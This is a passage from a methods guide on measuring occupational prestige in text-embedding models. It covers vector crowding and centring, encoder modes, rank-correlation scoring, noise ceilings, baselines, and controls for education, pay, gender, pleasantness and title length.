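Ridge regression is still worth trying on jobs despite these near-chance results. Erk and Apidianaki minimised plain squared error and repeated each fit with different random seeds, which suggests that the fits started from random directions. Minimising squared error alone leaves the part of a starting direction that the training words don't constrain, and this adds noise to predictions for new words. A ridge penalty shrinks that part to zero. Erk and Apidianaki also used sets of about 50 words, far smaller than the full GSS list.

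Success on held-out jobs is evidence only that the embeddings contain the prestige ordering. The same is true for the combined method, since it also uses ratings. To measure how prominent a fitted axis is, a researcher can rescale w to length 1 and report the share of the embeddings' variance that lies along it.

### When vectors crowd together

In many language models, most vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. This makes cosine similarities hard to interpret, because even unrelated texts get high scores.

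Whether a cosine counts as high depends on how many dimensions the vectors have. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions and 0.03 for 1,024. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots how this range narrows as d grows and suggests judging anisotropy against it. An average cosine of 0.3 between unrelated sentences would therefore be very high for a modern encoder.

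To see what crowding does, give each of the four jobs a third number, 10, so that the surgeon becomes (3, 1, 10):

| Pair | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon and hospital attendant | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Surgeon and aeronautical engineer | 0.84 | −0.8 |
| Surgeon and machine oiler | 0.82 | −1 |

The third number is the same for every job, so it makes all the jobs look alike without helping to distinguish them, and centring removes it.

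*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits a cosine into one term for each position in the two vectors, which shows how much each position contributes. The term for position i is uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|), and the terms add up to the cosine. In the surgeon–oiler cosine of 0.82, the third position contributes 0.91 and the other two together contribute −0.09. In the language models the paper tests, a few "rogue" dimensions account for most of the cosine similarity between words.

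Crowding harms a prestige axis less than you might expect from these cosines. Centring subtracts the same amount, u·m, from every job's projection, so it cannot change the ranking along a fixed axis. In a contrast of poles, subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever all texts share. A principal component also avoids the problem if the researcher centres the vectors first. Without centring, the component is often close to the direction of the average job vector.

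Similarity to a single phrase is more exposed. Its vector t contains a large share of whatever is common to all texts, so a job can score higher just by having more of that common part. If every job vector has length 1, then

xⱼ·m = (1 − |m|² − |xⱼ|²) / 2

Jobs whose vectors lie far from the average score lower, however prestigious they are. Using t − m in place of t removes this penalty. After centring, the job vectors should not be rescaled to length 1 again, because that would exaggerate small differences between jobs close to the average.

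### Standardising and stronger remedies

Centring corrects for a number that is large for every job, but a number that varies far more than the others can still dominate the first principal component. Standardising corrects for this by dividing each centred number by its standard deviation across the jobs.

But standardising also makes differences between the jobs more equal, and prestige is prominent only if it accounts for large differences. In the original four-job example, standardising turns the vectors into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The variance is then the same in every direction, so no single direction is the first component. The main result for the first component should therefore come from vectors that are only centred, with the standardised version as a check. If the component matches the survey only after standardising, prestige was not prominent in the original vectors.

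Whitening goes further by rotating and stretching the vectors until their numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally, so no principal component accounts for more variance than another. It can also make a contrast of poles match human ratings less well. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, whitening the word vectors of large language models lowered the average correlation between projections and people's ratings by about 20%. According to the paper, this happens because human judgements of different qualities overlap, and whitening removes some of that overlap from the vectors.

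Another remedy is to delete the few directions with the most variance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested this on 19 encoders by comparing their similarity scores with human labels for pairs of sentences. Nine were crowded, meaning one position in the vector held more than 1% of the total variance. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, a single position held 41%, and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

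Deleting the top ten directions raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42 for the crowded encoders. The benefit was specific to those directions, since deleting ten random ones barely affected how far other similarity measures outperformed cosine. For the ten well-spread encoders, deleting the top ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

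Most encoders trained for comparing sentences were in the well-spread group, though E5-Mistral was not. A researcher can check whether a new encoder belongs to this group by embedding a few thousand varied sentences and computing the largest share of variance in any one position. Job sentences alone are too similar for this test. For a well-spread encoder, centring is enough.

In a crowded embedding space, deleting the top directions of the job vectors would remove prestige itself if prestige is the main direction among them. The directions to delete should instead be computed from a varied set of sentences, and the results should be reported both with and without the deletion.

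### Settings on recent encoders

Many recent encoders turn the same sentence into different vectors depending on the settings. Some have separate modes for search queries and documents. Others accept a written instruction before the text, often only for queries.

Vera Pichardo measured the effect of the query and document modes on voyage-3.5-lite, a recent commercial encoder. When everything was embedded in one mode, an answer's cosines with the five anchor statements typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.10, even though the statements ran from very negative to very positive. For one lukewarm answer, they ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Embedding answers as queries and anchors as documents widened the typical spread from about 0.05 to 0.15.

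Multiplying every cosine by three would widen the spread without changing the order, so a wider spread does not necessarily mean a better ranking. Accuracy rose by six percentage points, which amounts to one more correct answer if the figure comes from the 17-case pilot. For a prestige test, the simplest choice is to embed job sentences and anchors in the same mode. Mixing modes is less risky when the axis is the difference between two poles than when it is a single phrase, because the subtraction cancels any shift that the document mode adds to all the anchors.

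Any written instruction should be as neutral as the main templates, for example "Represent this sentence for comparing occupations". An instruction that mentions prestige is worth testing only as a separate condition, like the prestige templates. If the encoder's documentation recommends an instruction, comparing a run that uses it with a run that uses no instruction will show how much it affects the results.

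Some encoders are also trained to put as much information as possible into the first numbers of each vector, so that a user can keep only, say, the first 256 of 1,024. If the full vectors had length 1, the shortened ones need rescaling to length 1 before centring. Shortening the vectors of an encoder without this training is arbitrary, because the order of its numbers has no particular meaning.

Shorter vectors make a supervised fit less likely to match the ratings closely by chance. With 860 jobs and 256 numbers per vector, a least-squares fit to scrambled ratings would correlate with them at about 0.55, compared with 0.95 for 768 numbers. However, the discarded numbers may hold some of the prestige ordering, and removing them may also change the first component. The full-length vectors are the better default, but if shortened ones do markedly better or worse, the write-up should include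 both results.

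## Scoring agreement between model and survey

Each job has a projection score from the encoder and a rating from the survey. Several statistics can measure how well the two agree, and the same encoder can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

### Four ways to score a ranking

Libovický used two-group accuracy, which ignores how far from the cut-off each job is.

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points on a scatterplot lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values with ranks first. Without ties, it is

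ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a job's two ranks and n is the number of jobs.

The easiest score to explain is the share of job pairs that the model puts in the same order as the survey. Random guessing gets 50% on average. Doubling the share and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation.

The ratings below are real and the projection scores are invented:

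| Job | Survey rating | Projection score | Survey rank | Encoder rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 7.7 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrician | 5.2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bookkeeper | 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bartender | 3.6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Janitor | 3.0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The encoder orders eight of the ten pairs correctly (80%), and the rank correlation is also 0.80. The Pearson correlation is 0.94, mostly because the surgeon is far above the rest on both scales. Without the surgeon, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.68 and the rank correlation to 0.60.

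The rank correlation is the best main score because the question is whether the model and the survey order jobs the same way. The Pearson correlation and a scatterplot are also worth including, because a large gap between the two correlations usually comes from a few extreme jobs or a curved relationship.

Libovický's 60 jobs form 1,770 pairs, and in 56 of them both jobs have the same published rating, so scoring needs a consistent rule for ties. For a rank correlation, tied jobs can share the average of their ranks. For the pair score, it is simplest to leave tied pairs out. Breaking ties at random adds noise for no benefit. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) avoids this noise with a formula for the average result over all possible ways of breaking the ties.

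### The missing middle

Libovický reported only accuracy, not a correlation with the survey ratings. Computing a correlation on the same 60 jobs would not have helped much, because the list has no jobs of middling prestige. In Smith and Son's list of mean ratings, the low-prestige jobs range from 2.6 (shoeshiner) to 3.7 (assembly line worker), and the high-prestige jobs range from 5.3 (fashion model) to 7.7 (surgeon).

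The list includes no occupations that score between 33.75 and 53.75 on the standard 0–100 scale. Scores peak sharply at around 44, according to Hout and colleagues, so that range holds roughly half of all occupations.

Suppose an encoder separates the two groups perfectly but orders the jobs within each group at random. Its rank correlation with the survey follows from four steps:

1. The low-prestige jobs take ranks 1 to 30, which average 15.5, and the high-prestige jobs take ranks 31 to 60, which average 45.5. The overall average is 30.5, so each group's average is 15 ranks away from it.
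2. The rank correlation is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by their variance. The variance of the numbers 1 to 60 is (60² − 1)/12, or about 300.
3. Random ordering within the groups contributes nothing to the covariance on average. Only the difference between the groups is left, and it contributes 15 × 15 = 225.
4. The average rank correlation is therefore 225/300 = 0.75.

The result barely depends on the number of jobs, as long as the groups are equal in size. More generally, for any encoder that separates the groups perfectly,

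ρ ≈ 0.75 + 0.25w

where w is the average of the rank correlations within the two groups. Three-quarters of the scale is used up before the encoder has ordered a single pair of jobs within a group. An encoder that got both groups exactly backwards inside (w = −1) would still reach 0.50.

| Encoder's ordering of the 60 jobs | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
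| Same as the survey | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Groups right, random order inside | 100% | 0.75 | 75% |
| Groups right, reversed order inside | 100% | 0.50 | 51% |
| Two jobs from each group in the wrong half, random order inside the halves | 93% | 0.65 | 72% |
| Random throughout | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |

The random rows are averages, and the table does not account for ties. The second encoder's rank correlation would usually fall between about 0.69 and 0.81 by chance alone. A correlation of 0.80 on this list would therefore not show that an encoder can distinguish a surgeon's prestige from a journalist's.

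Accuracy is even less informative about the order. An encoder that puts 56 of the 60 jobs in the correct half could have a rank correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.99.

The Pearson correlation is the most misleading of the four measures. About 93% of the variance in the 60 ratings comes from the difference between the high-prestige and low-prestige groups. An encoder that scored every high-prestige job 1 and every low-prestige job 0 would have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the survey.

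Something similar may have happened in the word-vector study by Grand and colleagues. Their highest correlation, 0.94, was for ranking first names by gender. The list had 20 common male names, 20 common female names and only 10 unisex ones, so most of the names probably formed two clusters. A less impressive 87% of pairs were in the right order.

### What extreme groups are good for

Researchers have selected cases from only the two ends of a scale since at least 1900, when Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32 (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005, *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*). For a fixed number of cases, choosing them from the ends gives the best chance of detecting a relationship, so Libovický's list was a reasonable way to find out whether the encoders capture job prestige at all.

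Sampling only extreme jobs makes the correlation too high. According to Preacher (2015), the inflation is greatest for correlations near 0.5, and results from extreme groups should not be generalised to the population. The slope of a regression line is not inflated in this way, so a researcher who has only extreme jobs can report how many units the projection score rises, on average, for each step on the survey ladder.

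There is also a correction, which Preacher and colleagues trace to a 1903 paper by Karl Pearson. If r is the Pearson correlation in one set of jobs, the estimate for another set is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where k is the standard deviation of the ratings in the new set divided by that in the old one. The ratings of Libovický's 60 jobs have a standard deviation of 1.65 steps. I take 1.1 steps as a rough value for all 860 titles, so k is 0.67. A correlation of 0.80 on the 60 jobs would then correspond to about 0.67 on the full list.

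But the correction assumes that a straight line fits equally well along the whole scale, which cannot be tested on a list without jobs of middling prestige. The encoder might separate professions from manual work but fail to rank the jobs in between. Scoring the encoder on the full list is easy and avoids the assumption.

### How precise an accuracy is

An accuracy based on 60 jobs is fairly imprecise. For 56 correct out of 60 (93%), the 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 97%. For 51 correct (85%), it is 74% to 92%.

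These intervals treat the jobs as a random sample of similar jobs, but Libovický picked them by hand. Testing the same 60 jobs in 13 languages does not give 780 independent observations, because a job that is hard to rank in Czech is probably hard to rank in Russian too.

Because both encoders are tested on the same jobs, it is better to compare them on the jobs that only one gets right than to check whether their intervals overlap. Suppose that one encoder gets 56 jobs right and the other 51 in the same language. In the clearest possible case, the better encoder gets the same 51 right, plus five more. If the encoders were equally good, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would have a probability of 2/32, or about 6%, so even this difference would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold.

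Choosing the axis's sign after seeing the results raises chance accuracy from 50% to the 55% mentioned earlier. When 60 jobs, half of them high-prestige, are ordered at random and split at the median, the upper half contains some number K of high-prestige jobs. The lower half then contains K low-prestige jobs, so 2K of the 60 jobs are classified correctly and accuracy is K/30. K averages 15 and typically differs from 15 by about 1.6. Flipping the axis whenever K is below 15 replaces K with 30 − K, which raises average accuracy to 16.6/30, or about 55%. An encoder that scores 60% is therefore only about 5 percentage points above chance.

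### The noise ceiling

Even an encoder that matched public opinion perfectly would not correlate perfectly with the survey, because each rating is an average over a limited number of people. The noise ceiling is the correlation such an encoder could expect. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, a paper on brain imaging, derives the usual formula:

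ceiling = √(true variance / observed variance) = √(1 − error variance / observed variance)

The observed variance is the variance of the published ratings across jobs. The error variance is the part of it due to the choice of raters. For one job, it is s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings of that job and n is the number of raters.

Smith and Son do not publish the spread of the ratings. If s, the standard deviation of a single title's ratings, is 2 steps, a title with 83 raters has a standard error of 2/√83 = 0.22 steps, or 2.7 points on the 0–100 scale, and an error variance of 0.048. With a standard deviation of 1.1 steps across titles, the observed variance is 1.21, so the ceiling on the correlation between model and survey is √(1 − 0.048/1.21) = 0.98.

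Survey error is therefore no excuse for a low correlation on the full list. It matters much more within a narrow range of jobs, where the true differences are smaller but the error is the same size:

| Set of jobs | Standard deviation of ratings | Ceiling if s = 1.5 | Ceiling if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 860 titles | 1.1 (assumed) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Libovický's 60 jobs | 1.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
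| The 30 high-prestige jobs | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The 30 low-prestige jobs | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Titles from 3.7 to 5.3, if evenly spread | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

These values are rough because they assume 83 raters for every title, although a few of the 60 jobs were core titles with up to 1,001. Preacher and colleagues also show that selecting cases by their observed scores makes reliability hard to estimate within the selected range. Still, the table shows why nobody should expect an encoder to order the low-prestige jobs well, since the survey itself can barely separate a dishwasher (2.8) from a janitor (3.0).

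With the individual ratings, no assumption about s is necessary. The researcher can split the raters in each batch into two random halves, compute each title's mean in both halves, and correlate the two sets of means. Each half has only half the raters, so the correlation r between them understates how reliable the full averages are. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

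The ceiling on the model's correlation with the survey is the square root of the survey's reliability. If ratings from two halves of the respondents correlate at 0.92, the reliability of the full survey is about 0.96 and the ceiling is about 0.98. Averaging the results over many random splits makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

### Which ceiling to divide by

Researchers often divide a correlation by the noise ceiling to show how close a model came to the best possible result. For example, in *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to particular words. Single ratings of words without context had a reliability of 0.40. Averages of eight ratings reached 0.84, which gives a ceiling of 0.92. The combined score of four models correlated with these averages at 0.73, or 80% of the ceiling (95%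 interval 75–85%).

When an encoder is compared with ratings averaged over many people, the ceiling should be based on how reliable that average is. One person's agreement with the others is much lower, such as the 0.61 from the 1989 prestige survey, and using it as the ceiling would overstate how well the encoder matches the survey. An encoder's correlation of 0.55 becomes 0.90 when divided by 0.61, but only 0.56 when divided by a ceiling of 0.98.

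Grand and colleagues seem to have used the wrong ceiling in 2018. They compared projections with the average ratings of about 25 people, but divided the resulting correlations by 0.76, the typical correlation between one person and the rest. This raised their median correlation from 0.47 to 0.61. By my calculation, the ceiling for averages of 25 such raters is about 0.99, and dividing by that gives a median of about 0.48.

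Their adjustment to the pair score also fails to account for guessing. They divided the encoder's 65% by the 73% that people achieved and got 90%. Guessing would score 50%, so the same method would put a model that only guesses at 68% of the human level. Subtracting 50 points from both scores before dividing gives 15/23, or 65% of the human level.

A comparison with individual people can also be useful, for example to test whether an encoder predicts someone's ratings as well as other people do. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* sets two bounds using groups of ten people. The lower bound is how well the average of nine people predicts the tenth. The upper bound is how well the average of all ten predicts that same person, which is slightly too high because the average includes that person's own ratings.

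The encoder's scores also contain some noise, because another set of templates would give somewhat different projections. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* sets a ceiling that allows for variability in both the human data and the model. For a prestige test, a ceiling that allows only for variability in the survey is the better default, because adjusting for the encoder's sensitivity to wording would hide a weakness in its scores.

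### Intervals for a correlation

A rank correlation should also come with a confidence interval, whose width depends mainly on the number of jobs. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.60 is about 0.40 to 0.74 with 60 jobs, and 0.55 to 0.64 with 860.

The bootstrap is more flexible because it can include other sources of uncertainty. It extends the earlier check on templates to the jobs as well, and one round has four steps:

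1. Draw as many jobs as the list contains, at random and with repeats allowed, so that some jobs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a set of templates in the same way, and average each job's vectors over that set.
3. Recompute the axis and the projection scores.
4. Compute the rank correlation with the survey.

The interval spans the middle 95% of the correlations from 2,000 rounds of resampling. Repeating the procedure with only the jobs resampled, and again with only the templates resampled, shows how much the result depends on the job list and how much on the wording.

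Near-duplicate titles should enter or leave a draw together; otherwise the interval will be too narrow. The researcher must use the same rule to set a principal component's sign in every round, and so needs to embed the two jobs that fix the sign even when the draw leaves them out.

When an axis is fitted to the ratings, cross-validation can test it on a rating already used in the fit. This happens if two copies of the same job are in different groups. Keeping all copies of a job in one group prevents it.

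To compare two encoders, a researcher should use the same draws of jobs for both and record the difference between their correlations in each draw. The interval for that difference is usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest, because a draw full of jobs that are hard to rank lowers both correlations.

### Baselines

An interval shows how precise a correlation is, but judging its size requires a baseline, which usually comes from shuffling. Grand and colleagues shuffled the item labels on the model's side 10,000 times and recomputed the scores each time. For a prestige test, the p-value is the share of shuffles that match the survey at least as well as the unshuffled scores do. Any choice that used the ratings, such as the sign, the best of several components or the ridge penalty, has to be made again for each shuffle.

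When a list contains two separate groups of jobs, a test that shuffles all the jobs is too easy to pass, because any encoder that separates surgeons from dishwashers will pass it. Shuffling the ratings only within each group preserves the split, so the baseline rank correlation for an encoder that separates the groups perfectly is about 0.75 rather than zero. An encoder that beats this baseline has matched at least some of the survey's order within the groups.

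Shuffling also cannot show whether the proposed axis matches the survey better than a random direction would. To test this, the researcher can draw several thousand random directions in the embedding space, project the jobs onto each, and measure how well the resulting rankings match the survey, ignoring the sign of the correlation.

Random directions in the embedding space can match the survey surprisingly well. Suppose 40% of the variance in the job vectors lies along a direction that matches the survey perfectly, and the rest is spread thinly over many unrelated directions. The median Pearson correlation between a random direction and the survey, ignoring sign, would then be 0.48. If the matching direction held only 6% of the variance, the median would be 0.17. With shuffled ratings and 60 jobs, it would be about 0.09 in either case.

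If random directions through the job vectors also correlate strongly with the survey ratings, then prestige, or something closely related to it, is spread through much of the variation between the vectors. A correlation of 0.50 for a carefully built axis is then little better than a random direction would achieve. Reporting the share of random directions that beat the axis makes this easy to see.

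### Correlation within the middle band

The most direct way to address the missing middle is to compute the rank correlation separately for titles rated between 3.7 and 5.3. This band includes electrician, bookkeeper, elevator repairer and several hundred other titles.

The correlation in the middle band will almost certainly be lower than on the full list because narrowing the range shrinks any correlation, so a drop does not prove that the encoder fails there. If ratings in the band are evenly spread, their standard deviation is 0.46 steps, compared with about 1.1 for the full list, so k is 0.42. The correction formula from earlier turns a full-list correlation of 0.70 into 0.38. An encoder that reaches about 0.38 in the middle is therefore doing as well there as elsewhere, while one that reaches 0.10 probably separates only the extremes.

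Grand and colleagues ran a similar check by removing the ten most extreme items from each list. Across the 31 lists with significant results, the median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, and agreement between people fell from 0.80 to 0.66. The two declines did not differ significantly, so the method did not depend on extreme items more than agreement between people did.

A researcher can also sort the pairs in the pair score by how far apart their survey ratings are. With 83 raters per title and s = 2, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of 0.31 steps, so a gap of less than about 0.6 steps could easily be chance. "Funeral director" and "funeral home director" are exactly 0.6 apart. A researcher can learn little about an encoder from its errors on such close pairs, but errors on pairs more than two steps apart are serious.

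### What to report

The minimum for a prestige test is short enough to fit in one table:

| Result | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation on the full list | Number of titles, how the sign was fixed, and a 95% interval from resampling jobs and templates |
| Noise ceiling | How it was estimated, with the unadjusted correlation beside it |
| Rank correlation from 3.7 to 5.3 | Number of titles, the interval, and the value expected from the narrower range |
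| Share of pairs in the right order | Separate figures for gaps below 0.6 steps, from 0.6 to 2, and above 2 |
| Shuffled baseline | Number of shuffles and which choices each one repeated |
| Random-direction baseline | Median correlation, ignoring sign, and the share of directions that beat the axis |

If the axis was fitted to the ratings, every figure should come from jobs held out of the fitting. Two-group accuracy should be added only for comparison with the 2023 results, along with the cut-off rule and the interval.

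Publishing the projection score of every job in every template also helps, because anyone could then compute a different score or check a suspicious result. The file would have 17,200 rows for the full set of titles and templates.

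## Checking that the axis measures prestige

An axis can match a prestige survey without measuring prestige. Surgeons have more schooling than dishwashers, earn more and work in a different field, so an axis that follows any one of these differences will put the two jobs in the right order. Testing a rival explanation requires a measurement of it for every job:

| Rival explanation | What to measure for each job |
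|---|---|
| Education | Share of workers with at least some college |
| Pay | Share of full-time workers earning $45,000 or more |
| Gender make-up | Share of workers who are women |
| Pleasantness | People's ratings of the words in the title |
| Line of work | Field, such as health or food service |
| Length and frequency | Number of tokens in the title, and how often it occurs in a large collection of text |

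Hout and colleagues published a data file that covers the first three for all 539 census categories.

### Education and pay

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would agree if a third were held constant. Write a for the axis, p for prestige and e for education. The partial correlation between axis and prestige is

r(a, p | e) = [ r(a, p) − r(a, e) × r(p, e) ] / √[ (1 − r(a, e)²) × (1 − r(p, e)²) ]

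Suppose the axis correlates with prestige at 0.70 and with education at 0.75, and prestige correlates with education at 0.85. These numbers are invented, but 0.85 is close to the real correlation between prestige and the best combination of education and pay. The partial correlation between the axis and prestige, controlling for education, has a numerator of 0.70 − 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.0625 and a denominator of about 0.35. Controlling for education therefore lowers the correlation from 0.70 to about 0.18.

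The remaining correlation is also hard to measure precisely. The 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.08 to 0.42 with 60 jobs, and from 0.10 to 0.26 with 539 categories.

Even a partial correlation clearly above zero can be misleading, because the education figures are imperfect. The public data merge 48 of the census categories with others, so sociologists get the same figures as other social scientists. The share with some college also doesn't distinguish a job that takes two years of college from one that takes ten. Suppose an axis correlates with true education at 0.80 and has no other connection with prestige, while prestige correlates with true education at 0.85. If measured education correlates with true education at 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.29 instead of zero. Also controlling for the share of workers with a college degree, which is in the same file, should reduce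 this problem.

To control for education and pay together, a researcher can use both to predict the projection scores and, separately, the prestige scores, then correlate the two sets of prediction errors. Converting everything to ranks first gives a partial rank correlation. Because the education and pay figures describe whole categories, it makes sense to first average the projection scores of the titles in each category.

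### Does removing education remove prestige?

A good objection to this test is that holding education constant may remove part of what the survey measured. People may respect surgeons, for example, partly because surgeons train for so long. Some sociologists in the 1970s went further and treated prestige scores as error-prone estimates of a job's socioeconomic position, which would leave little separate prestige to find.

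The survey may also measure the remaining part poorly. *The effect of occupational status on health* (Combs, Freeland and colleagues, 2023) argues that prestige scores miss the cultural esteem that some occupations carry. If an encoder picked up this esteem, its agreement with the survey would not improve.

As the objection says, a low partial correlation doesn't prove that an axis has nothing to do with prestige. But the researcher can compare it with the value expected from an axis that measures only prestige, with some noise. If that axis correlated with prestige at 0.70, it would correlate with education at about 0.60 (0.70 × 0.85), and the partial correlation would be 0.46. For an axis that measured only education, perfectly recorded, the partial correlation would be zero. The example's 0.18 is closer to zero than to 0.46, and its correlation of 0.75 with education is higher than the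 0.60 expected from the prestige-only axis.

The axis's reliance on education may not matter to someone who wants a rough ranking of jobs by prestige, but it should be a serious concern for anyone studying respect for work that pays badly.

A riskier alternative is to remove an education direction from the vectors and then recompute the axis. That direction would almost certainly contain some prestige, which would be removed with it. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) describes a similar problem with job words. If the estimated direction for grammatical gender also contains social meaning, removing it erases some of that meaning.

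### Jobs where standing and pay part company

Some jobs have much more or less prestige than their pay suggests. In Smith and Son's list, priests have a mean rating of 6.3 and soldiers 6.1, while casino managers have 4.6 and lobbyists 4.2. The gaps between the two pairs, 1.5 to 2.1 steps, are too large for survey error to explain. An axis that follows pay should tend to put the lobbyist and the casino manager above the priest and the soldier.

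Ranking priests highly is evidence that the axis doesn't measure pay, but it could still measure education, since priests usually have a lot of schooling. Soldiers are a better test because many have neither a degree nor high pay. Home-care aides for the elderly (5.1) and longshoremen (3.8) are another useful pair because neither job requires much schooling, but longshoremen generally earn far more.

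Four jobs are too few to show whether the axis measures prestige, because a random ranking would put the priest and the soldier above the other two one time in six. A better test is to take every pair in the full list in which the higher-rated job has the lower pay, and report the share that the axis orders as the survey does. That share would be 0% for an axis that followed pay perfectly and 100% for one that followed prestige perfectly. Repeating the test with education in place of pay, and then with the socioeconomic index that combines pay and education, shows which of these measures the axis follows.

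A researcher who wants a short list can choose the jobs whose ratings are furthest from the index's predictions. Some of those ratings will be extreme partly by luck. Using half the raters to choose the jobs and the other half to score the axis prevents that luck from affecting the score.

The military titles are even closer in meaning. "Soldier" got 6.1, "enlisted man in the army" 5.3 and "army private" 4.9. A private has the lowest rank, which may explain some of the difference, but the titles overlap too much for pay and schooling to easily explain all of it, and "soldier" seems to be a more respectful word.

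### Gender and pleasantness

Gender make-up barely predicts the ratings once education and pay are included, so it is more likely to distort a good axis than to make a bad one look good. Word vectors have a strong gender factor, and if an encoder's axis partly follows it, jobs done mostly by women will get projection scores that are consistently too high or too low. This can be tested by predicting the survey ratings from the projection scores and checking whether the errors correlate with the share of women.

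This check is still needed when the job titles are gender-neutral. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) warns that embedding models may infer gender from implicit cues such as word choice and writing style. "Nurse" is neutral in English, but it appears next to "she" many times in an encoder's training text.

A more serious possibility is that the axis measures pleasantness instead of prestige. *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* places stigmatised and illicit jobs at the bottom of the British ranking, and words for such jobs tend to have unpleasant connotations. An axis that measured only pleasantness would therefore also place these jobs at the bottom.

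The American list includes many jobs whose prestige ratings don't match how pleasant their titles sound. Pollution control engineers (5.8), narcotics investigators (5.6) and supervisors of corrections officers (5.5) have respectable ratings despite the grim words in their titles. Jobs with more cheerful titles, such as ice-skating rink attendant (2.6), donut machine operator (2.8) and department store gift wrapper (3.1), have low ratings. If an axis ranks gift wrappers above narcotics investigators, it is probably measuring pleasantness rather than prestige.

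For a test on all the jobs, people's ratings of the words are a better control than a pleasantness axis built from the same encoder. The encoder may place "pleasant" and "respected" close together, and controlling for pleasantness would then remove some of the prestige as well. The British ratings of social value can be a further control, because they measure a reason other than prestige for thinking well of a job.

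### Line of work

An axis could separate health from food service and match the survey fairly well without ordering the jobs inside either field. Ladders of jobs from a single field show whether this is happening:

| Field | Jobs in survey order, with mean ratings |
|---|---|
| Restaurants | Executive chef 5.7, restaurant owner 5.2, head cook 4.0, short-order cook 3.3, dishwasher 2.8, table clearer 2.3 |
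| Airlines | Pilot 6.6, flight engineer 6.2, airplane mechanic 5.5, flight attendant 4.6, ticket agent 4.0 |
| Schools | Principal 6.5, high school teacher 6.1, teacher's aide 4.9, crossing guard 4.1, playground monitor 3.2 |
| Courts | Municipal judge 6.9, lawyer 6.4, judge's law clerk 5.7, paralegal 5.1, bailiff 4.4 |

The four ladders contain 45 pairs of jobs from the same field. An axis that only separates fields would order about half of them correctly. The equivalent test on the full list is to subtract each field's average from both the ratings and the projection scores, then correlate what is left.

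Success here rules out line of work but not education, because most of these ladders also run from more schooling to less.

### Length and frequency of titles

Libovický's high-prestige job titles were shorter on average than the low-prestige ones, and common titles may get different vectors from rare ones. Length and frequency are both easy to measure and can be included as controls in the partial correlation. Length should be counted in the encoder's own tokens, since "bartender" may be one token in one model and three in another. Frequency is best measured on a logarithmic scale, because the most common titles occur thousands of times as often as the rarest.

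A simpler test for length is to rank only the one-word titles, such as surgeon, lawyer, plumber, roofer and janitor. If their scores still correlate with the survey, length does not explain the correlation. The researcher can also add a phrase like "from a nearby town" to every title and check whether the projection scores shift by different amounts.

*Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* replaces job titles with descriptions of the work, which lets every text be the same length. But this also removes the titles' connotations, and for "soldier" those seem to be part of the prestige.

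### Control tasks

An axis fitted to survey ratings may also succeed by memorising jobs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a test for this problem in probes, which are models trained to predict some property from vectors. A fitted prestige axis is a simple probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that predict, for example, whether a word is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random type, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the types were random, a probe could predict them only by recognising individual words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

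| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels, but the neural network could learn almost anything. Sets of vectors can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. In one language model, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

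The control for prestige is the shuffled baseline described earlier, except that each job must keep the same shuffled score in every template. This matters most when the probe is fit on individual sentences rather than averages. If "They work as a plumber" is in the training set and "My cousin is a plumber" is in the test set, the probe can learn the score for plumbers and reproduce it, whether that score is real or shuffled. A high correlation on the shuffled scores reveals this overlap between the sets.

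The control is much less informative when whole jobs are held out, as they should be. The shuffled score of an unseen job is unpredictable, so the correlation will be near zero for any encoder. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best model for a control task memorises labels and predicts the most frequent one for words it has not seen.

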